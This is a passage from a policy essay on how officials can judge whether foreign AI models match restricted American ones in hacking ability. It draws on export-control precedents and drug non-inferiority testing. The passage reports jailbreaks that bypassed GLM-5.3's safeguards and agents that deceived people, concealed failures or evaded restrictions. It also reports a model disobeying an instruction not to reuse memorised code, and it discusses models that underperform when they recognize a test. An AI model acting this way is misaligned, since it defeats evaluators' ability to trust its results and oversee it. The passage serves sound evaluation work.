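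Evidence from real attacks is more likely to suggest a false gap in capability than a false match. Blanco reports that on October 6, more than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, and considered this a reason to doubt the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks was relevant to how much harm the release had done by then, but it was not good evidence about capability, since CAISI and Anthropic had already measured that. Attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines leave no records with its developer, and victims often keep quiet. Traces of an attack can also suggest a false match, because an attacker can leave a rival's tools or a false account name behind.

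Intelligence reporting can cover models that the other methods can't, such as one that a company has shown only to its government. An intercepted test report or an informant in the laboratory might reveal that the model exists, who uses it and for what. But such reporting can overstate or understate foreign capabilities, with no consistent bias. A source who wants to seem valuable may exaggerate, and an agency that missed a secret project will report nothing. A foreign government can plant false information, and officials at home can publish only the parts that suit their policy. A secret AI model would probably be even harder to confirm than the supercomputer China announced in the 1990s, because it has no building or machine of its own to photograph.

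Combining these kinds of evidence helps more when their errors are independent. A news story that repeats a developer's score adds no evidence, but an intercepted internal report that agrees with the score comes closer to being a second piece of evidence.

### Correcting a claim by the developer's record

An official who has to rely on a developer's scores can at least check how its earlier ones held up. Say a company has made several claims that independent testers later repeated. The average difference between its scores and theirs, d, is the best simple correction for the next claim. The uncertainty of that correction is

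± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of past comparisons and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. The multiplier t makes up for having few comparisons. For a range that should contain the next difference 95 percent of the time, t is 12.7 with two comparisons and 2.1 with twenty.

DeepSeek's scores for V4 Pro were 0.1 and 6.6 points higher than CAISI's on two tests that both organizations ran. These two comparisons are too few to give a useful correction for DeepSeek's next score on their own. Subtracting the average difference, 3.35 points, would leave an uncertainty of about 71 points in either direction. Twenty comparisons with the same scatter would reduce that to about 10 points. Evidence from other developers can also help if they report scores in similar ways.

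Even 10 points may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the next claim is like the earlier ones. DeepSeek's two differences came from a science test and a programming test, and neither is strong evidence about hacking ability. The official also needs the error in the *difference* between two models. If a developer's setup raises its own model's score and the American model's score by the same amount, correcting only one score creates a false gap.

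Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, so it had no track record in that area. Its GLM-5.3 scores begin one, and they look credible. The Japanese finding fits the size of the improvement Z.ai reported, and Anthropic's tests confirmed that the model could build working exploits. The problem was the emphasis on CyberGym, which lowering the scores would not have corrected.

Independent measurements of older models can also mislead. UK AISI's measurement of GLM-5.2's lag, combined with Epoch AI's estimate of Mythos Preview's lead, had suggested that a GLM model would match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 came close in exploit development in August 2026, at least half a year sooner. Even the range that allowed for Epoch AI's uncertainty did not begin until November. Forecasters could not have told from a single model's lag that its developer was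 about to train heavily on security tasks.

### When a capability exists but few people can get it

Z.ai's delay may be an early sign that Chinese developers will show outsiders less. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for holding back weights before. Z.ai conducted the review itself in less than two weeks. If the Chinese government required a review before every release, those reviews could take longer, and officials in Beijing would know a model's capabilities well before anyone abroad did.

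Export controls would limit testing further. Jamison cited reports that China is considering tighter controls on its most advanced models, which are the ones an American official would most want to test. If China banned the publication of weights, CAISI could no longer run the latest Chinese model on its own servers. It might still buy access to a hosted version, unless the controls covered that too. The best Chinese model that outsiders could test would then lag behind the best one China had, and a measured lag of eight months might mean either that China had slowed down or that it had stopped publishing its best models.

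Limits like these affect who can use a capability as well as who can measure it. As with the legal test of availability, a model that a Chinese company keeps inside its offices may be a substitute for some users and not others. The Chinese government may be able to rely on it, because it could ask for access or for the results, but a bank in Brazil or a criminal in Romania could not rely on it.

GLM-5.3 went through several of these stages in August. Selected partners had access first, then paying customers could use a filtered service, and after August 25 anyone with enough chips could run the weights. Z.ai had planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but that plan failed once the weights were released. The released model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of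 the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

### Models that may recognize a test

The methods described so far assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. It could hold back on dangerous tasks, either because it learned in training that testers dislike them or because its developer wants it to look weak. It could also follow rules more carefully than usual, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

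The 2026 evidence from Chinese models includes behavior that would make such a problem hard to spot. In September, according to AsiaOne, Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which AI agents built on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to write out code from memory, but the model repeatedly did and used that code to reach correct answers. These cases show that a correct answer, or a report of failure, can be a poor guide to what the model did, though they don't prove that the models knew they were being tested.

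A model that holds back on tests makes the results more uncertain because the evaluator doesn't know how often it does so. If a model succeeds in 30 percent of test runs, its true rate might be 30 percent. But if it recognized half of the runs as tests and deliberately failed all of those, its rate elsewhere would be 60 percent. The error can also differ between the two models being compared, so it may not cancel out.

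Irregular recommends monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its actions and results. With open weights, evaluators can also train the model further to see whether a hidden ability appears. Closed models are harder to judge partly because a hosted service may show only a summary of the reasoning and rarely allows that kind of training.

### What to presume when the evidence is missing

One position is that officials should presume there is no match until someone shows one. Part 768 works this way, since whoever files a claim has to support it and BIS needs evidence for all four criteria. Without that burden, a company could get a restriction lifted by pointing to a secret Chinese model that nobody can examine. The presumption also guards against wrongly lifting a restriction, which is harder to reverse than wrongly keeping one. But the strongest evidence may never become public, or may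 come late. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared three weeks after anyone could download the weights.

The opposite position is to presume that rivals have whatever they could plausibly have built. Its supporters can argue that a government has every reason to hide its best hacking model, so evidence would be lacking whether or not the model existed. But a generous reading of "plausibly" would imply that China already has everything and that no restriction can ever work. To be useful, the presumption needs limits based on chips, known training methods and the strength of the models that rivals publish.

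On August 17, before GLM-5.3's weights came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with strong cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be excessive, because Kimi K3 had written no complete exploits in the government tests. That was a fair reading of the published tests, but Kimi K3 was another company's model, and GLM-5.3 turned out to be much better at writing exploits. Brockman was closer to the truth about GLM-5.3's capability, but as of early October, the public record of attacks had not yet supported his prediction of harm.

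The two presumptions suit different decisions. Publishing the weights of a restricted model is irreversible, so an official might want to be 90 percent sure of a match before allowing it. Starting software repairs early requires less certainty. If being unprepared for a real match would be five times as bad as making unnecessary repairs, starting them makes sense once the chance of a match is above one in six. An official who put that chance at 40 percent in mid-August could reasonably have kept the restriction and started the repairs.

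Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview in April. It expected other developers to develop the same ability but still limited access to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

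## How the cases compare, and a procedure drawn from them

The table lists nine cases by date. It leaves out OpenAI's clause about rivals and the EU code's test, because no one has publicly used either to compare a restricted model with a foreign one.

| Case | Items compared | Measure | Tester | Standard set in advance | Evidence of availability | Outcome | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
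| Supercomputers, 1995–96 | US export limits and the strongest machine too hard to control | MTOPS, a hardware rating | Stanford researchers, from product data | Conditions for a useful control, but no clear definition of "uncontrollable" | Age, price and sales of Western machines | Higher limits in 1996 | Higher again in 1999 |
| Encryption, 1995–2000 | Foreign and US products | Number of products and strength of method | NSA; George Washington University survey | None for quality | Products on sale | Much looser rules in 2000 | Checks on sensitive buyers still in place in 2001 |
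| Etching tools, 2014–15 | Chinese tools and a US control entry | Feature size and evenness | BIS | Minimum performance, but no margin | Visits to a Chinese producer and a user | Formal match; license exception for civilian buyers | New controls on chipmaking equipment in 2022 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Closed models and the best open-weight one | Training operations and a set of benchmarks | Two US agencies, in the plan | A rule with two conflicting descriptions | Published weights only | No decisions | Withdrawal from May 2025 |
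| gpt-oss, 2025 | An American model and three Chinese ones | Biology tests | OpenAI, partly with SecureBio | A private threshold for danger, but no margin for a match | Published weights | Release | Stronger open-weight models by 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | V4 Pro and US models | Nine benchmarks and a combined score | CAISI | Choice of tests, but no margin | Published weights | Estimated lag of eight months | Estimated lag of six months for GLM-5.2 |
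| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Outputs from one bypass and those of eight other models | Success at reproducing the outputs | Anthropic | None | Public access, mostly to American models | End of controls, in return for commitments | Similar comparisons in a draft severity scale |
| GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 2026 | Both models and leading US ones | Bug-finding, exploit development, simulated attacks | Security companies; UK AISI and CAISI | No margin | Published or promised weights | Parity in the press, a gap in government tests | GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview in August |
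| GLM-5.3, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and two versions of Mythos | Mainly exploit development | Z.ai, then Anthropic, CAISI and others | No margin | A hosted service, then published weights | Close to Mythos Preview, short of Mythos 5 | Estimates of the lag between four and seven months |

The table can't show how often such judgements go wrong, because its cases are not a random sample. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* (2009) lists satellites, stealth materials and machine tools alongside computers and encryption as exports that caused controversy.

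None of the testers said in advance how large a shortfall they would still accept as a match. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came closest. Before the etching assessment began, it published the feature size and evenness that a tool had to reach, but these were only minimums. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) likewise examined 16 published claims that a model compressed to run on less hardware was equivalent to the original, and found that none had stated a numerical margin beforehand.

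The comparison often did not decide the outcome either. The US government loosened controls in four of the cases, but only the etching decision rested on a formal finding of a match. When the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Control List in 1996, it exempted those products from the foreign availability rules. According to a note in the U.S. Code, it said it could not make the facts about foreign products public or let courts review them without revealing classified information.

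Developers with a stake in the answer made the first comparisons for gpt-oss, Fable 5 and GLM-5.3. The findings about AI went out of date much faster than those about machines. Seven years passed between the etching decision and the new controls, while GLM-5.3 made the July findings about GLM-5.2 outdated within weeks.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI report that the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven of ten runs.

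Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples, gives a probability (the p-value) of about 0.057 for a split at least as uneven as one and six if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if p is below 0.05, so the difference between one success in ten runs and six in ten is not significant, even though the scores are too far apart to call a match. Against the model with seven successes, p is about 0.020 and the difference is significant, so the outcome of a single run can change the verdict.

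A small test can miss even a large difference. If "no significant difference" counted as a match, a company could announce a match just by running very few tests.

Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* describes a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference. Only 23 percent used a suitable test with a limit set in advance.

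### Non-inferiority testing

Drug regulators use a method that avoids the mistake. When a deadly disease already has an effective treatment, giving some patients a placebo would be unethical, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one and try to show that the new drug is not much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how.

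The researchers first choose a non-inferiority margin, M. After the trial, they calculate a confidence interval for the new drug's score minus the old drug's, a range of true differences that fit the results reasonably well. The new drug passes only if the whole interval lies above −M. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, call this margin a key feature of the method. Researchers can't set it at zero, because proving exact equality would take an infinite sample, as *Through the looking glass* points out.

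Under this method, the new drug counts as inferior until the evidence shows otherwise, so a small trial tends to fail. Kimi K3 had only ten runs, and its true completion rate could be as much as 75 percentage points below that of the model with six successes, according to a common calculation for small samples. It would pass only if officials accepted a shortfall of about that size.

The method is one-sided, which suits a claim of foreign availability, because a foreign model that is better than the restricted one can still substitute for it even though the two are not equal.

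### CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 points for overall ability, GPT-5.4 mini at 749 ± 46 and Opus 4.6 at 999 ± 27, where the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin of error for their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, that is √(28² + 46²), or about 54 points.

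| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | Smallest margin that V4 Pro would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro minus GPT-5.4 mini | +51 | −3 to +105 | About 3 points |
| V4 Pro minus Opus 4.6 | −199 | −238 to −160 | About 238 points |

V4 Pro is therefore non-inferior to GPT-5.4 mini with a margin close to zero. With 90 percent intervals, which researchers often use in equivalence trials, it would pass with no margin, and the margin needed against Opus 4.6 would fall to about 232 points.

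On CAISI's scale, a model that trails another by 232 or 238 points has just over a quarter of the stronger model's odds of solving a task. If Opus 4.6 solved half of a set of equally difficult tasks, a model 238 points weaker would solve about 20 percent of them, which few people would call a match.

The errors are probably not quite independent, because CAISI estimated the scores together from overlapping sets of tasks. Correcting for that would require the results on each task. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tests, which could matter more.

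### Choosing the margin is a policy decision

Any margin between 3 and 238 points gives the same two answers for V4 Pro. The choice of margin matters much more in a close case such as GLM-5.3.

GLM-5.3 produced almost as many working exploits as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. But if each model had 410 independent attempts, GLM-5.3's true success rate could still be about 6 percentage points lower. The two would therefore count as equal if the allowed gap were 7 points, but not if it were 5. Mythos Preview succeeded only about 14 percent of the time, so allowing a 7-point gap could let a model half as good at developing exploits count as its equal.

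An official can't determine from statistics whether a model that is half as good is close enough, because that depends on how the model would be used. A professional team that can try again many times might lose little by using the weaker model. If an attack needs dozens of steps in a row to succeed, a success rate a few points lower on each step could make the weaker model nearly useless. The FDA likewise calls the acceptable loss "a matter of clinical judgment".

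The FDA's method does set an upper limit on the margin, which is how much worse a new drug may be than an existing one. Past trials showed that streptokinase, a heart attack drug, lowered the death rate by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, or 2.1 on a cautious estimate. Regulators wanted a newer drug, reteplase, to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so they required its makers to rule out a death rate more than 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. A margin above 2.1 points could have led them to approve a drug with no benefit.

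The same reasoning works for a restricted model if officials compare it with what people can already use. In CAISI's July assessment, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5, a public product, scored 41 percent. With a margin above 16 points, officials could count GPT-5.5 as a match for Mythos Preview, which would make the comparison pointless. Officials who wanted a match to have at least half of Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 would set the margin at 8 points or less. The advantage for an ordinary criminal may be larger than 16 points, because CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with its filters off.

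### Whether the test can tell models apart

Carelessness usually makes a trial fail to show that one drug is better than another, but it can make a non-inferiority trial succeed when it shouldn't. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains that a trial unable to detect differences makes treatments look more alike than they are.

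The agency considers a three-group trial scientifically ideal, with one group each receiving the new drug, the old drug and a placebo. If the old drug, which is known to work, does no better than the placebo, the trial probably can't detect real differences, so a close result between the two drugs means little. Evaluators can do the same with AI by including a model they know to be much weaker. Claude Haiku 4.5 served that purpose in Anthropic's test of Fable 5's outputs, and Haiku's success at the exploit task showed that the task was too easy.

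A test also needs enough tasks. When both models take the same ones, Singh's method depends on d, the share of tasks on which one model succeeds and the other fails. Adapted to a 95 percent interval, the formula for the number of tasks is

n = 7.85 × d/m²,

where m is the margin as a fraction. With that many tasks, two equally good models have about an 80 percent chance of passing. If they disagree on 20 percent of the tasks, a 5-point margin requires about 630 tasks and a 2.5-point margin about 2,500. With only 41 tasks, the number of flaws in ExploitBench, the smallest practical margin would be about 20 points if evaluators counted only complete exploits.

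The European draft discourages choosing a margin to suit the limits of the test, which evaluators may be tempted to do. It says researchers should instead admit that they can't demonstrate what they wanted to.

Two models with similar total scores can also have different abilities. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their average scores differed by only 0.58 points, but on nearly 18 percent of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. In a hacking test, officials would want to know whether the tasks only the restricted model solved were the most dangerous.

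### A procedure

The following procedure draws on the cases and the medical method. No government or company has adopted it as a whole, and the cost estimates are rough.

1. Name the capability, the people the restriction should stop, and the tasks that would show the capability. The June order against Fable 5 named two models, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company then defended the outputs it had seen, while David Sacks worried about everything a bypass might unlock. Whoever imposes the restriction should do this step, with technical advice. It might take a small group a few days.

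2. Fix the margin and the tests in writing. OpenAI said other open models scored "near" gpt-oss without defining the word. Officials or company managers should choose the margin, because they answer for the decision, and testers should tell them how many tasks it requires. The plan should also name the weaker model that will check the test's sensitivity. Writing all this down takes little time, but it commits officials to a result they may not like. If the tests are secret, the agency can publish a hash of the plan.

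3. Test the restricted model without its safeguards. When refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored far below V4 Pro on science questions it could probably have answered. Only the developer can provide unfiltered access, short of someone stealing the weights. Anthropic has offered government testers early access to some future models, along with staff and computing power. The main cost is security, since more people get access to the dangerous version. If the question is what ordinary customers can do, testers also need a run with the safeguards on.

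4. Give both models equal elicitation. OpenAI gave further training to gpt-oss but not to the Chinese models, so its results could not be used to measure an American lead. Testers should use the same budgets and several scaffolds, and give both models further training where the threat calls for it. Suppose both models complete a network attack about 65 percent of the time and the margin is 10 points. Testers would need about 360 runs with each model. At the advertised prices for Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, that would cost about $47,000, though a restricted model might cost more. Further training could cost much more. Government institutes and specialist companies such as Irregular could do the work. If the foreign model is closed, testers can't train it and should report that limit.

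5. Use held-out tasks. Remembered code contributed to many of GLM-5.3's correct answers in Irregular's test. This is probably the most expensive step, because specialists have to write hundreds of new tasks and check that they are fair. CAISI and UK AISI already keep private tests. An examiner from outside the government should be able to inspect them, since a test that only one side has seen will not convince the other.

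6. Judge availability separately. GLM-5.3's underlying ability may have stayed the same throughout August 2026, but the number of people who could use it changed enormously. Export officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies can find out who has access, how much they can run and what it costs them. In one estimate, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* put the work of answering a foreign availability request at about 255 hours for people outside the government. That covers all four legal criteria, so availability alone should take less.

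7. State how confident the finding is. The result can be a match, a shortfall larger than the margin, or unresolved. Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag ranged from four to seven months, and an official who saw only one of them would have had false confidence. The testers should publish the interval, who paid for the work, and the result on each public task. This costs almost nothing, but none of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with results on each item of the tests it relied on.

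8. Set a review date. A forecast based on GLM-5.2 put a match with Mythos Preview in spring 2027, and GLM-5.3 came close in August 2026. For hacking, three months between reviews would be reasonable, with an earlier one if a strong new model appears or running costs fall sharply. The agency behind the restriction should pay for the review. Testers can reuse their tasks if they have stayed secret, so later rounds should be cheaper.

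Delay is the main practical objection to a procedure like this, but an assessment could take only weeks if officials complete steps 1 and 2 when they impose a restriction and testers keep a stock of unused tasks. UK AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, using tests they already had. Without such preparation, an assessment might take as long as the five months BIS needed for etching tools, and another model would probably have appeared by then.

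### Who has to prove a match

The burden of proof matters most when a result is unresolved, which will often happen with small tests. Non-inferiority testing puts the burden on whoever claims a match, while an ordinary test for a difference puts it on whoever denies the match. Officials who choose a statistical test are therefore also choosing which side prevails when there is too little evidence to settle the question.

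When a release can't be undone, whoever wants it should have to prove that the foreign model matches the restricted one. A developer that wants to publish a restricted model's weights on those grounds should first have to pass the test, and someone else should run it.

Passing at the 95 percent level does not mean the match is 95 percent likely to be real. Suppose one in five claims of a match is true, and a good test passes 80 percent of the true claims and at most 2.5 percent of the false ones. A claim that passes is then about 89 percent likely to be true, just short of the 90 percent an official would want if a false match were nine times as bad as a false gap. If poor elicitation or contaminated tasks let 10 percent of the false claims through, the figure drops to 67 percent, and adding more tasks of the same kind would not fix either problem.

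The burden of proof can also be unfair when the other side holds the evidence. A company that had to prove in 1996 that foreign encryption was just as good would have been arguing against classified evidence. A Chinese developer or an outside researcher can't run Mythos 5 without its safeguards. Anyone who holds evidence the other side needs should therefore have to provide it, at least to an independent examiner with a security clearance. A developer that refuses access to its restricted model should not be able to use the resulting uncertainty to get the restriction lifted. If a government won't show its evidence to any examiner, its claim that no match exists should count for less.

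Reversible restrictions need a different rule, because a control that needs no further justification can last for years after it has stopped working. As later amended, the *Export Administration Act of 1979* put much of the burden on the government. A national security control that only the United States maintained expired after six months unless the Secretary of Commerce had found that there was no foreign availability, or the President was negotiating for other countries to adopt it. A finding of no availability allowed renewals of up to six months each, while negotiations allowed only two such renewals. The President had to explain each renewal to Congress.

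For some less sensitive goods, an applicant for an export license could complain that Commerce had not reviewed the control for a year. If Commerce did not finish a review within 90 days, the control ended.

A similar rule could work for access to a closed model through its developer's service. The government would have to renew the control with fresh evidence, and could reimpose it if it lapsed by mistake. Automatic expiry would be dangerous for weights, because a missed deadline could lead to a permanent release. An agency that controlled both could let the limit on customer access expire while keeping the limit on the weights until someone had shown a match.
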